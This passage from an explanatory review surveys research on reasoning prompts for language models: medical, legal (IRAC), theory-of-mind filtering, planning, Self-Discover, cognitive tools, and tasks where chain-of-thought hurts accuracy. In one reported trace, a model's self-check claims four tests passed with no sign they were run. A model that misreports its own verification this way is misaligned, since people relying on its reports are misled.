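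Savage and colleagues also claim that if a model presents its reasoning the way doctors do, a doctor can use that reasoning to judge whether to trust the answer. This claim doesn't depend on accuracy. Two of the researchers, both physicians, read 100 of GPT-4's differential diagnoses without seeing the original question, the right diagnosis or the grade. They found false logic or inaccuracies in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones.

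If GPT-4 got 78 of these 100 cases right, in line with its overall score, the physicians would have found errors in about 14 rationales for right answers and 14 for wrong ones. Half of the rationales with detected errors would therefore accompany wrong answers. Among the rationales that passed, about 11% would accompany wrong answers, compared with 22% before the check. The check would be a useful filter but not enough on its own, especially since a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

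However, the physicians didn't read any rationales from the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Mistakes in those might be just as easy to find, so the result supports reading a model's reasoning but doesn't show that the medical format helps.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, tested the differential diagnosis format on physicians. Those who saw a model's standard output were 5.0 points more accurate than those who received no advice (95% interval −1.8 to 11.8), and those who saw a differential diagnosis were 2.5 points more accurate (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither gain was significant. The experiment found that the format of the advice matters a great deal, but it provides no evidence that physicians do better with a differential diagnosis than with standard output.

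### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

Law schools teach students to analyze a case in four steps, known as IRAC: identify the issue, state the rule that governs it, apply the rule to the facts and draw a conclusion. *Legal Prompting* (Yu, Quartey and Schilder, 2022) tried such sequences on COLIEE, a yearly competition with questions from the Japanese bar exam. The model gets one or more articles of the Civil Code and must decide whether a statement is true.

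According to one statement, a family court that has placed someone under "assistance" may cancel its decision without a request once the grounds for it no longer exist. Under the article provided, the court must cancel the decision at the request of the person concerned, a close relative or certain others. The issue is whether the court can act without a request. The rule refers to a request and nobody has made one, so the conclusion is that the statement is false.

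With the best of these legal prompts, GPT-3 answered 81.48% of the 81 questions from 2021 correctly and 74.31% of the 109 from 2022. The best earlier systems had scored 70.37% and 67.89%. A fuller version of the work, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Yu, Quartey and Schilder, 2023), reports that "Let's think step by step" scored only 62.96% and 70.64% with the same model, text-davinci-002, so the legal prompts improved on a simple request for steps. On the 2021 questions, though, a plain prompt scored 74.07%, so part of the legal prompts' large lead over the request for steps came from how badly that request did.

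The fuller version also tests nine sequences on the newer text-davinci-003. These are the main results.

| Prompt | 2021 (%) | 2022 (%) | Correct answers out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 72.84 | 75.23 | 141 |
| IRAC | 75.31 | 70.64 | 138 |
| Topic, rule, explanation, analysis, counterarguments, conclusion | 80.25 | 71.56 | 143 |
| Topic, rule, issues, analysis, conclusion | 77.78 | 74.31 | 144 |
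| Eight solved questions from earlier exams | 76.54 | 78.90 | 148 |

Over the two years, IRAC produced three fewer correct answers than "Let's think step by step." The best legal sequence produced three more, but it was the best of nine tested on these same questions. Seven of the nine each got 61 of the 81 questions from 2021 right, so the choice of steps named in the prompt seems to have made little difference. On the 2022 questions, all nine did worse than "Let's think step by step."

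Yu and colleagues tested the significance of their best 2021 score only against that year's winning system (65 correct answers to 57) and report p = 0.0518. That value is consistent with a test that treats the winner's score as exact. Allowing for chance in both scores raises p to about 0.15. Yu and colleagues caution that the legal prompts may fit one year's questions by luck, and that it is unclear whether prompting teaches a model to "think like a lawyer".

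Their printed example gives another reason for doubt. The prompt contains the line "Approach: Issue, rule, application, conclusion", but the model answers "False" before writing any analysis. It then explains that the person may not set one debt off against another, which is what the statement claimed. The analysis contradicts the verdict but comes too late to correct it. Readers can't detect this from the accuracy score. *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios* (2023) makes the related criticism that Yu and colleagues graded only the conclusion, not the reasoning path.

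In *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, Jiang (2023) had more success with a similar hint, telling the model to treat the law as the major premise, the facts as the minor premise and the judgment as the conclusion. GPT-3 models did better on Chinese criminal cases with this hint than with chain-of-thought prompting.

Two teams tried IRAC on newer models in 2026, again with COLIEE questions. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used 264 questions from three years. Compared with a zero-shot prompt, IRAC changed average accuracy by −0.5 points for Qwen3-32B, −0.1 for Qwen3-30B, +1.1 for Qwen3-8B and +1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. All four changes could be due to chance. However, both prompts asked for the verdict first and then a brief reason, so IRAC's four steps had little opportunity to help.

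*Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) is by the other team, which won the 2026 competition for this task. On 258 validation questions, Qwen3-235B scored 84.5% with IRAC and 84.1% with the team's standard prompt, a difference of one question. The standard prompt was also a process hint, with instructions to read the requirements and then check exceptions, negations and words such as "all" or "any". The result therefore shows only that IRAC did about as well as a checklist written for the task. A majority vote across nine pairings of model and prompt raised accuracy to 91.9%, a much larger gain than any change of prompt produced.

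Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO*, argue that IRAC gives the order of work but doesn't represent how legal provisions depend on one another. Their alternative makes the model state the relevant provisions and their relations, then the facts, and then a judgment on each option. It also adds eleven instructions that the team refined by studying errors with legal experts, and a system that retrieves the right provisions. They say this layout makes the reasoning easier to audit, and Savage and colleagues make a similar claim about diagnoses.

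IRAC may be more useful in training than in a prompt. *Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought* trained Qwen2.5-7B on IRAC reasoning from a stronger model and then rewarded it for keeping to the structure. The model's accuracy on bar exam questions rose from 47.9% to 58.1%, and the paper attributes the gain to IRAC rather than to chain-of-thought reasoning in general.

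### Removing what a character doesn't know

According to simulation theory, people work out what someone else thinks by first putting themselves in that person's position and then asking what they would believe there. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a two-prompt method, SimToM, for false-belief questions, which ask about someone who has missed an important event.

In their example, a woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man replaces it with oat milk. She then adds cinnamon, which he doesn't see, and a customer gets the drink. What kind of latte does the woman believe the customer got? The right answer is whole milk with cinnamon, but models often give the real contents, oat milk with cinnamon.

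The first prompt gives the model the story and asks only which events the woman knows about. If the model answers correctly, three remain: she filled the cup with whole milk, she added cinnamon, and the customer got the drink. The second prompt contains the question and this shorter story instead of the original, so whole milk is now the only milk in the text. For a question about the man's belief, the first step would keep the oat milk and drop the cinnamon.

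A process hint is an instruction on how to use the information a model has, whereas this method changes the information. With the full story, the model has to treat the oat milk as real but ignore it when describing the woman's belief, while the filtered story only requires it to report what the text states. The model still has to do the hard part, working out who saw what, but it does so in response to the first prompt.

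Wilf and colleagues used two sets of short stories, BigToM and ToMi. The table gives the percentage of false-belief questions answered correctly. Guessing would give 50%, but a model that always describes the real situation would get them all wrong.

| Model | BigToM: plain | BigToM: step by step | BigToM: SimToM | ToMi: plain | ToMi: step by step | ToMi: SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5 | 31.5 | 70.5 | 28.25 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
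| Llama 2 13B | 41.25 | 52.25 | 61.75 | 39.25 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41.0 | 56.25 | 70.5 | 67.25 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0 | 93.25 | 92.0 | 25.5 | 74.25 | 87.75 |

SimToM beat both other prompts in six of the eight comparisons, by 9.5 to 23 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the ToMi scores of every model except GPT-4. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) cites several other tests in which chain-of-thought prompting helped little with such questions, or made errors worse because the model started from the wrong person's perspective.

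Wilf and colleagues then varied the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo to find out what produced the gain.

| Version | BigToM (%) | ToMi (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt that describes both stages | 50.75 | 58.75 |
| General reasoning in the first prompt, answer in the second | 37.25 | 31.75 |
| SimToM | 70.5 | 81.0 |
| SimToM with three examples of filtering | 90.5 | 85.5 |
| Filtering by people | 96.0 | 96.0 |

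The first row is the closest to an ordinary process hint. The model had to list the events the character knows about, imagine being that character, and answer from those events alone, with the full story still in the prompt. It scored about 20 points lower than with SimToM, and on ToMi it did worse than with the plain prompt, so describing the procedure wasn't enough. The second row shows that an additional call to the model wasn't enough either. Self-consistency, which takes a vote over several chains of thought, scored only 33.5% on ToMi.

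GPT-3.5-Turbo got nearly everything right when people filtered out the conflicting information by hand. This mostly confirms that the model could read a short story and report what was in it. It lacked a reliable way to decide what the character knew, and three examples of how to do this improved its BigToM score by 20 points.

Filtering also makes some questions harder to answer, because they depend on the events it removes. For example, ToMi includes questions about where an object really is. If 400 of the 1,000 ToMi questions were about false beliefs, as seems likely from the scores, GPT-4's accuracy on the other 600 fell from about 94% with the plain prompt to 88% with SimToM.

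Not every story has a narrator who knows everything. Wilf and colleagues tried 30 questions about real situations, where taking someone's perspective often means inferring facts instead of removing them. For a blog post about an unanswered message, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced a useful guess that the recipient had been busy with schoolwork. In another case, it invented the entire premise of the person's perspective.

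Later tests have been less favorable. In *UniToMBench* (2025), SimToM lowered false-belief scores for all five models. GPT-4o fell from 89.5% to 79.5%, GPT-4o mini from 72.0% to 67.0%, Gemma 2 27B from 70.8% to 65.2%, Llama 3 8B from 60.5% to 49.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 42.3% to 15.7%. A model that already gets nine in ten questions right has little to gain from filtering and can lose correct answers when the filter drops something relevant, but this can't fully explain the results, since GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score without SimToM and lost the most.

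According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally do no better on questions about mental states than comparable models without reasoning training. Researchers have therefore kept developing the filtering approach. *Mind the Perspective* describes a version that repeats the masking for nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks.

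However, results published under the name SimToM don't always test the same method. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the model first writes notes on what the character can observe. The second prompt contains both the notes and the original story, with an instruction to use only the notes. The model can still see the whole story, so this version is closer to the single prompt that lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by about 20 points than to the method Wilf and colleagues proposed.

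## General lists of thinking operations

The procedures in the previous section each suit one kind of question. Other researchers have written process hints for any problem, such as to make a plan, break the problem into parts or check the answer. Hints this general reveal almost nothing about the solution, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain any gain. But the hints usually make the model write more, and some versions call the model several times per question, so the extra computation might explain the gain instead.

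### Making a plan first

For *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003 on 100 GSM8K problems with the prompt "Let's think step by step", and it got 46 wrong. It had misunderstood 27 of these problems, skipped a step in 12 and miscalculated in 7. To prevent skipped steps, they told the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out step by step. In a longer version of the prompt, they also told it to extract the relevant variables with their numbers, work out intermediate results and pay attention to the calculation.

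The table gives accuracy in percent on two sets of math word problems.

| Instruction | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 56.4 | 69.9 |
| Extract variables, then solve | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| Extract variables, calculate intermediate ones, then solve | 54.8 | 70.8 |
| Plan, then carry out the plan | 58.2 | 72.0 |
| Plan, with the detailed instructions | 59.3 | 75.7 |
| Eight demonstrations with chains | 58.4 | 80.3 |

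Across six math tests, the short planning instruction averaged 2.5 points more than "Let's think step by step", and the detailed one averaged 6.3 points more, within a point of prompting with demonstrations. But more detail didn't always help. Telling the model to extract variables without making a plan lowered its GSM8K score by 6 points.

Part of the gain comes from choosing the best wording. Wang and colleagues tried several versions of the detailed instruction, and their main results for GSM8K and AQuA use the version that scored highest on the test itself. On AQuA, three versions scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%, although they differed only in phrases such as "make a complete plan". The baseline, which had only one wording, scored 38.9%, so the worst version was still 4 points better, compared with 7 for the best.

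The model wrote the requested plan in 90 of 100 responses to the short instruction. On the 100 problems used to study mistakes, the detailed instruction reduced wrong answers from 46 to 39. Skipped steps fell from 12 to 7 and miscalculations from 7 to 5. Misunderstandings stayed at 27, since a plan based on a misreading of the problem doesn't correct the misreading.

### Choosing operations for the task

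A single instruction can't suit every task equally well. Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Discover*, therefore gave the model 40 short descriptions of ways to think, such as critical thinking or splitting a problem into smaller ones, and let it choose. The method has three preparatory prompts:

1. **Select.** The model picks the descriptions that seem useful for the task.
2. **Adapt.** It rewords them for the task. For arithmetic, splitting the problem might become calculating each operation in order.
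3. **Implement.** It turns them into a form with named fields.

These prompts include a few unsolved examples of the task, and the third also contains a human-written form for a different task. The model then fills in its own form for each question. This form is a process hint that the model generates based on a supplied list.

One task gives the drawing commands for a shape and asks what the shape is. When asked for steps or a plan, the model made a wrong claim early and never recovered. The form made it go through the commands in order, which showed that the path ended where it began, and the model correctly answered that the shape was a heptagon.

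The table gives accuracy in percent. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks, and Thinking for Doing tests whether a model can choose an action by working out what people know or want.

| Model and prompt | BIG-Bench Hard | Thinking for Doing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, plain | 56 | 30 | 45 |
| PaLM 2, step by step | 60 | 40 | 42 |
| PaLM 2, Plan-and-Solve | 61 | 42 | 49 |
| PaLM 2, Self-Discover | 67 | 69 | 50.5 |
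| GPT-4, plain | 58 | 51 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 75 | 52 | 71 |
| GPT-4, Plan-and-Solve | 73 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-4, Self-Discover | 81 | 85 | 73 |

The gain on Thinking for Doing is hard to attribute to writing out steps, because requests for steps or a plan raised GPT-4's score by only 1 or 2 points, while the form raised it by 34. The model made the form after seeing several examples, so the form may have helped by specifying in advance what the task requires. Testing a form with neutral fields, such as "first step" and "second step", would show how much of the gain comes from the chosen operations and how much from the format.

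The gains on MATH were small. The test used only 200 problems, so GPT-4's 2-point advantage over a request for steps amounts to four problems. Zhou and colleagues found that 87.5% of PaLM 2's forms for MATH were correct, meaning an expert could solve the problem by following them. Most failures came from calculation mistakes. As with step-back prompting, the model found a suitable approach more reliably than it carried it out.

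### Eight operations in a fixed or free order

Kramer and Baumann (2024), in *Unlocking Structured Thinking in Language Models with Cognitive Prompting*, took their operations from cognitive psychology and from computer models of human thought such as ACT-R. They describe the aim as finding the best sequence S* of operations from a set C:

S* = argmax f(S)

Here f(S) is performance with the sequence S, which may have to meet conditions, such as starting with goal clarification and ending with integration. In their experiments, one version of the prompt fixes the order, and the other, which they call reflective, lets the model choose each next operation. The experiments don't search for the best sequence.

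The operations have broad definitions. Pattern recognition, for example, means noticing similarities to familiar problems, and generalization means applying a principle to related problems. For math, the researchers turned the eight operations into more concrete instructions.

| Operation | Instruction for math problems |
|---|---|
| Goal clarification | Restate the problem |
| Decomposition | List what is given |
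| Filtering | Identify what to find |
| Reorganization | Assign variables to the unknowns |
| Pattern recognition | Define each variable |
| Abstraction | Set up equations |
| Generalization | Solve the equations |
| Integration | Check the solution |

Some of these instructions have little to do with the operation they stand for. For example, defining a variable stands for recognizing a pattern, and solving an equation stands for generalizing. The right-hand column is a sensible routine for algebra, much like the detailed Plan-and-Solve instruction, so a good score with it is little evidence about the psychological theory. The routine also fits some problems badly. Suppose Rick is thinking of a positive factor of 14, Steve is thinking of a positive factor of 42, and their numbers are the same. Every factor of 14 also divides 42, so there are four possible numbers (1, 2, 7 and 14), and setting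 up equations is unnecessary.

On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 70% with every prompt. Llama 3.1 70B scored 87% without cognitive prompting, 89% with the fixed order and 91% with its own order. On 1,000 common-sense questions, cognitive prompting raised the small model's score from 60.5% to over 74%, but the large model scored 84% without it and 81% when it chose the operations itself. Kramer and Baumann attribute this drop to the large model going through too many steps, and suggest limiting the number. The large model's figures come from a single run.

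So model size doesn't predict which models benefit. The gains more likely differ because the baselines left different amounts of room for improvement, but the experiment can't settle this because it has no prompt that simply asks for steps. The small model's 14-point gain on common sense may be an ordinary chain-of-thought effect.

When the large model could choose its own sequence of operations for GSM8K, it most often picked only goal clarification, decomposition and pattern recognition. It scored higher this way than with all eight operations, so a problem may not need the full list. For common-sense questions, it used more than 300 different sequences, each between one and ten times.

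### Operations that the model can call

With cognitive prompting, the model works through all the operations in one continuous text. Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, argue that the operations may then interfere with one another. They turned each one into a separate prompt, or "tool", that the model can call while it reasons:

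- **Understand question** identifies the concepts in the problem, extracts the important information and suggests useful theorems.
- **Recall related** supplies two or three similar problems with solutions, an idea taken from analogical prompting.
- **Examine answer** looks for mistakes in the reasoning so far.
- **Backtracking** finds the first wrong step and proposes another way to continue from there.

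The main prompt describes the tools and lets the model decide when to use them. When the model calls one, the program pauses the model's output and runs the tool's prompt on the same model in a fresh context. It then adds the result to the main text, and the model continues. The model can also have Python code written and run, which is the only source of new knowledge from outside.

In one printed example, Llama 3.1 8B had to find the greatest common divisor of 3339, 2961 and 1491. With the plain prompt, it used a sound method, Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. It correctly found that 3339 leaves a remainder of 378 when divided by 2961, but then wrote that 2961 = 7 × 378 + 375, when the remainder is 315. This mistake led it to the answer 3.

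With the tools, the model first called "understand question", which recommended factoring all three numbers into primes and mentioned Euclid's algorithm as an alternative. The model then called the code tool, and the resulting program used Python's built-in function for common divisors instead of the recommended factoring and returned 21. Next, the model called "examine answer", which approved the program and listed four tests as passed, although the trace shows no sign that anyone ran them. The model then gave the correct answer, 21.

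In this example, Python corrected the error. The model already had a working method and had only miscalculated, which code prevents. The cognitive tools before and after the program made no visible difference to the answer. Code can also hide weak reasoning. Megagon Labs' *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, reports that tools such as code interpreters raised models' accuracy by up to 19.3 points while their reasoning got worse, because they often substituted the tool's output for reasoning.

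### Comparing the tools

Ebouky and colleagues tested each tool separately on 50 math questions and compared the full set with Kramer and Baumann's fixed list. The table gives accuracy in percent, from the first version of their paper.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.8 | 79.6 | 48.7 | 52.8 |
| Cognitive prompting | 74.0 | 82.0 | 47.1 | 66.0 |
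| Understand question only | 78.6 | 82.5 | 59.4 | 79.5 |
| Recall related only | 76.1 | 84.2 | 53.2 | 75.1 |
| Examine answer only | 77.8 | 84.0 | 50.9 | 74.9 |
| Backtracking only | 80.5 | 82.9 | 57.2 | 78.2 |
| All four tools | 80.0 | 88.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |

The full set of tools beat cognitive prompting by 6 to 14 points, which Ebouky and colleagues credit to separating the operations. They also say that cognitive prompting reliably matches or beats the plain prompt, but it scored slightly lower for two of the four models. With 50 questions, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the comparison is fairly rough for any single model. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the separation, because the two methods use different operations and only the tools come with code.

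For Llama 3.3 70B, any one of the four tools raised the score by 22 to 27 points, and having all four added almost nothing more. Since tools as different as recalling similar problems and looking for a wrong step helped about equally, the gain may come from something they share. All the tool conditions use the same main prompt, which tells the model to reason before answering, forbids it to give up and promises a million dollars for a correct solution.

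The plain prompt is "Solve the math problem:" followed by the question. As printed, it doesn't specify an answer format, while the tool prompt does, so a program could have more trouble finding the final answer in responses to the plain prompt. This difference might also help explain why Llama 3.3 70B scored only 4 points more than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B with the plain prompt, but 20 points more with the tools. The comparison lacks a control that uses the same main prompt and the code tool, but none of the cognitive tools.

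The tools also helped on harder problems. Averaged over three sets of competition problems, the gains ranged from 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 7B to 17.4 for Llama 3.3 70B. The best-known result is for AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. The version of *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, reports that the tools raised GPT-4.1's score from 32% to 53%, above that of o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model. The first version reported a rise from 26.7% to 43.3%, just below o1-preview's 44.6%.

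The 21-point gain amounts to about six problems. A score on 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 with tools or o1-preview is better, and their order changed between the two versions. Later reasoning models score far higher than both. OpenAI reports 95.2% for o3 and 98.7% for o4-mini on AIME 2024, with ordinary tools.

### Extra calls and extra text

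In the common divisor example, the model answered the plain prompt in one response. With the tools, it wrote four parts of the main text and answered three further prompts, and each gave it another chance to catch a mistake, so a fairer baseline would be a vote over seven ordinary chains of thought.

Ebouky and colleagues don't include such a comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from the operations themselves. The Plan-and-Solve experiments suggest how large the effect of extra computation can be. Wang and colleagues also tested two of their instructions with self-consistency, using ten attempts per problem. The table gives accuracy in percent.

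| Instruction | GSM8K, one attempt | GSM8K, ten attempts | SVAMP, one attempt | SVAMP, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 56.4 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 81.7 |
| Plan, with the detailed instructions | 59.3 | 73.7 | 75.7 | 84.4 |

On GSM8K, making ten attempts instead of one raised the score of the simple sentence by 14.3 points. With ten attempts each, the planning instruction scored 3.0 points higher than the simple sentence, so an advantage can remain when both prompts get the same number of attempts. If Wang and colleagues had compared ten attempts with the planning instruction to one with the simple sentence, the difference would have been 17.3 points, which is a less fair measure of the instruction's effect. On SVAMP, the instruction's advantage shrank from 5.8 points with one attempt each to 2.7 with ten.

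Methods given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of computation. The detailed instruction makes the model list variables and write a plan, so its responses are probably longer. Ten responses of 200 tokens contain less text than one response of 3,000, so counting calls would rank them in the wrong order. The model also has to process the prompt each time, so long instructions add computation to every attempt.

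Zhou and colleagues report that Self-Discover beat both a vote over ten chains of thought and a vote over 40 responses that each used one of the descriptions. It made only one call per question plus three per task, which they describe as 10 to 40 times less computation. But they compared the methods on just two tasks and counted only calls, and they acknowledge that Self-Discover has longer inputs and outputs than a chain of thought. It may well take less computation than 40 separate responses, but the factor of 40 overstates the saving. For MATH, the model also made a new form for every problem, so the preparation had to be repeated each time.

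*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) measured seven reasoning strategies by both calls and tokens. It also examined self-evaluation, in which the model judges its own output, as many of these strategies require. It concluded that self-evaluation could improve results with little extra computation, but that models at the time were mostly incapable of it. This is a reason to doubt the "examine answer" tool in particular. That tool added only 2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that vouched for four tests without running them.

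A placebo tool would separate the effect of the operations from the effect of the extra computation. It could run in a fresh context and return about as much text as the real tools, but with a neutral instruction such as "Write more about this problem." If the model did equally well with the placebo, the names and contents of the operations wouldn't matter.

### Imitating how a particular person thinks

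Lists of mental operations might make a model's reasoning more like a person's even where they don't improve accuracy. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* with the work of 217 AI researchers, 100 of whom were included in the main experiments. They extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from the introductions to each researcher's papers. They then gave a model this material for earlier topics and asked it to reason about the researcher's latest topic as that person would.

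GPT-5-nano compared the results with the researcher's real reasoning and habits and scored them from 1 to 5 on five measures, such as whether the text started from the same premises and avoided approaches the researcher had criticized. One prompt added guidance based on theories of cognition. The table shows averages over the five measures.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
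|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.09 | 3.52 |
| Another researcher's history | 2.88 | 3.36 |
| The researcher's own history | 3.12 | 3.56 |
| Guidance from cognitive theories | 3.33 | 3.97 |
| The researcher's actual reasoning on the new topic | 3.71 | 4.17 |

The guidance raised the average by 0.21 for Llama and 0.42 for Qwen, compared with the researcher's own history. Gu and colleagues conclude that such prompts help moderately and that the benefit depends on the underlying model's ability. This is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it firmly. Gu and colleagues also suspect that the guidance changes how a model expresses its reasoning more than how deeply it abstracts.

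The scores support that suspicion. They were clearly higher with a researcher's own history than with somebody else's, but barely higher than with no history, so most of that difference comes from the wrong history lowering the score. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.18 without any history, about the same as Qwen when it could read the researcher's actual reasoning. A model that has no information about a person can't be imitating that person's habits, so the scale must partly measure how clear or sophisticated the reasoning is. Guidance could therefore raise the score just by making the reasoning clearer or more sophisticated.

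Human readers judged the outputs much less favorably than GPT-5-nano did. Three doctoral students read 100 outputs that GPT-5.1 had written with the researcher's own history but without the theoretical guidance. GPT-5-nano's scores for this condition averaged 4.2 out of 5, but the students found that only 2% of the outputs carried over the researcher's way of thinking, and they classed 51% as simple imitation of earlier work.

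## When asking for steps adds nothing or does harm

Nearly every hint so far came with a request for steps or led the model to write them anyway. Sprague, Yin and colleagues found in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) that how much such a request helps depends heavily on the task ("CoT" stands for chain of thought).

### Large gains in math and logic

Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. They collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompts and prompts for a direct answer from 110 of those papers. Writing steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking coin flips, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. The average score across these three kinds of task rose from 45.5 to 56.9, while the average for all other tasks rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

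They don't count that last gain as a success, because a chain of thought takes more computation than a direct answer. Some of the exceptions also involve hidden calculation. For example, one BIG-Bench task about following directions mostly requires counting steps, although it looks like a test of spatial reasoning.

Published results may be unrepresentative, since researchers tend to test a method where they expect it to work. So the team also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and tailored the rules for extracting answers to each model and dataset. Asking for steps raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but made little or no difference on tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

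On 13 datasets that test knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, asking for steps still produced a significant gain in 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro, which both include math, and another ten were on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps by design. When the team sorted the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the response, those with one accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain.

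Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out what the steps contribute. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, the plan is the equation 1.2 × n = 48, and executing it means solving for n, which gives 40. The team had models write such plans as Python programs, or as formal statements for logic problems. The model then answered directly from the plan or worked through it in steps, or an external program executed the plan instead.

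Working through a plan helped more than having the plan and answering directly, especially in math, and using an external program to carry out the plan usually worked best. For many models and datasets, having a plan and answering directly didn't produce most of the gain. Hints that name a relation or a procedure mostly help with planning, so if a model already plans well but makes mistakes carrying out the plan, a hint about the plan will correct little. Step-back prompting and Self-Discover both had this problem.

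Sprague and colleagues leave open whether asking for a more specific way of thinking, such as ruling out options, would help where a general request for steps doesn't. The 2022 demonstrations for CommonsenseQA, which ruled out options, brought little or no gain.

### Tasks on which thinking makes people worse

Asking for steps can also lower accuracy. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology to find tasks where this happens. They expected a chain of thought to hurt when thinking in words makes people worse at the task and the reason for this also applies to models. They chose six tasks that meet the first condition and judged that three of them also meet the second.

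One of the three uses artificial grammars. Such a grammar is a small diagram of points joined by lettered arrows, and any path from start to finish spells a valid string. Suppose the arrows allow a T, then any number of Ps, then an S. The strings TS, TPS and TPPS are valid, but TPTS isn't. People can often tell valid strings from invalid ones without being able to state the rule, and in some studies they do worse when they try to put it into words.

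The models saw 15 valid strings and had to judge whether a new one was valid. Half of the new strings were valid, and the other half had one letter changed. One prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No", while the other asked the model to reason first. The table gives accuracy in percent on 4,400 questions from 100 grammars.

| Model | Answer only | Reasoning first | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | −23.1 |
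| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 61.95 | −6.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | +1.8 |

The paper's best-known figure, a loss of 36.3 points, is the difference between two models' scores. On 440 of the questions, GPT-4o scored 94.0% without steps and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. With steps, GPT-4o scored 62.5% on the same questions, a loss of 31.5 points.

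In the second task, the model had to find a face it had just seen among five similar ones. All six models did worse when asked to think step by step, though the drop was not significant for one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. Language is poorly suited to describing small differences between faces, which limits written steps by people or models.

In the third task, the model sorted ten vehicles into two classes and learned after each guess whether it was right. It went through the list until it got all ten right, for up to 15 rounds. One feature, such as being made for cold or warm climates, predicted the class for 80% of vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique license plate, so after the first round, the model could look up the plate in the conversation and repeat the correct answer.

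GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds without steps and 12.5 with them. With steps, its accuracy levelled off at about 80%, which is what the general rule alone would achieve. Liu and colleagues think the steps made the model rely on that rule instead of the answers it had already received. If so, an instruction to check the license plate first might have prevented the problem, but they didn't test one.

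For the other three tasks, they expected the human pattern not to carry over:

- **Contradictory statements.** People are worse at noticing a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true. Most models were close to guessing without steps, so they had little to lose. On one set of statements, GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% with steps, although Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.
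- **Tilting glasses.** People judge better at what angle water will spill if they imagine tilting the glass instead of reasoning in words. Models have no experience of movement to draw on, and steps made no significant difference to their scores.
- **Choosing an apartment.** People who deliberate over dozens of facts can choose badly because they can't remember them all. Models had all the facts in the prompt. When the best apartment was clearly better than the others, steps raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 43% to 20%, but largely because it often failed to give an answer.

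In the version published in 2025, Liu and colleagues call the results for these three tasks "mixed", which describes them better than the earlier statement that there were no negative effects.

They also compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues' experiments. According to their conference poster, they found significantly more cases where steps did harm, and the losses were larger. Psychology therefore seems useful for identifying where steps might do harm. It is less useful for predicting the result on a new task, because someone has to judge whether the human limitation applies to models. For the contradictory statements, that judgment depended partly on how well models did without steps, which has to be measured.

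### Better on average but less consistent

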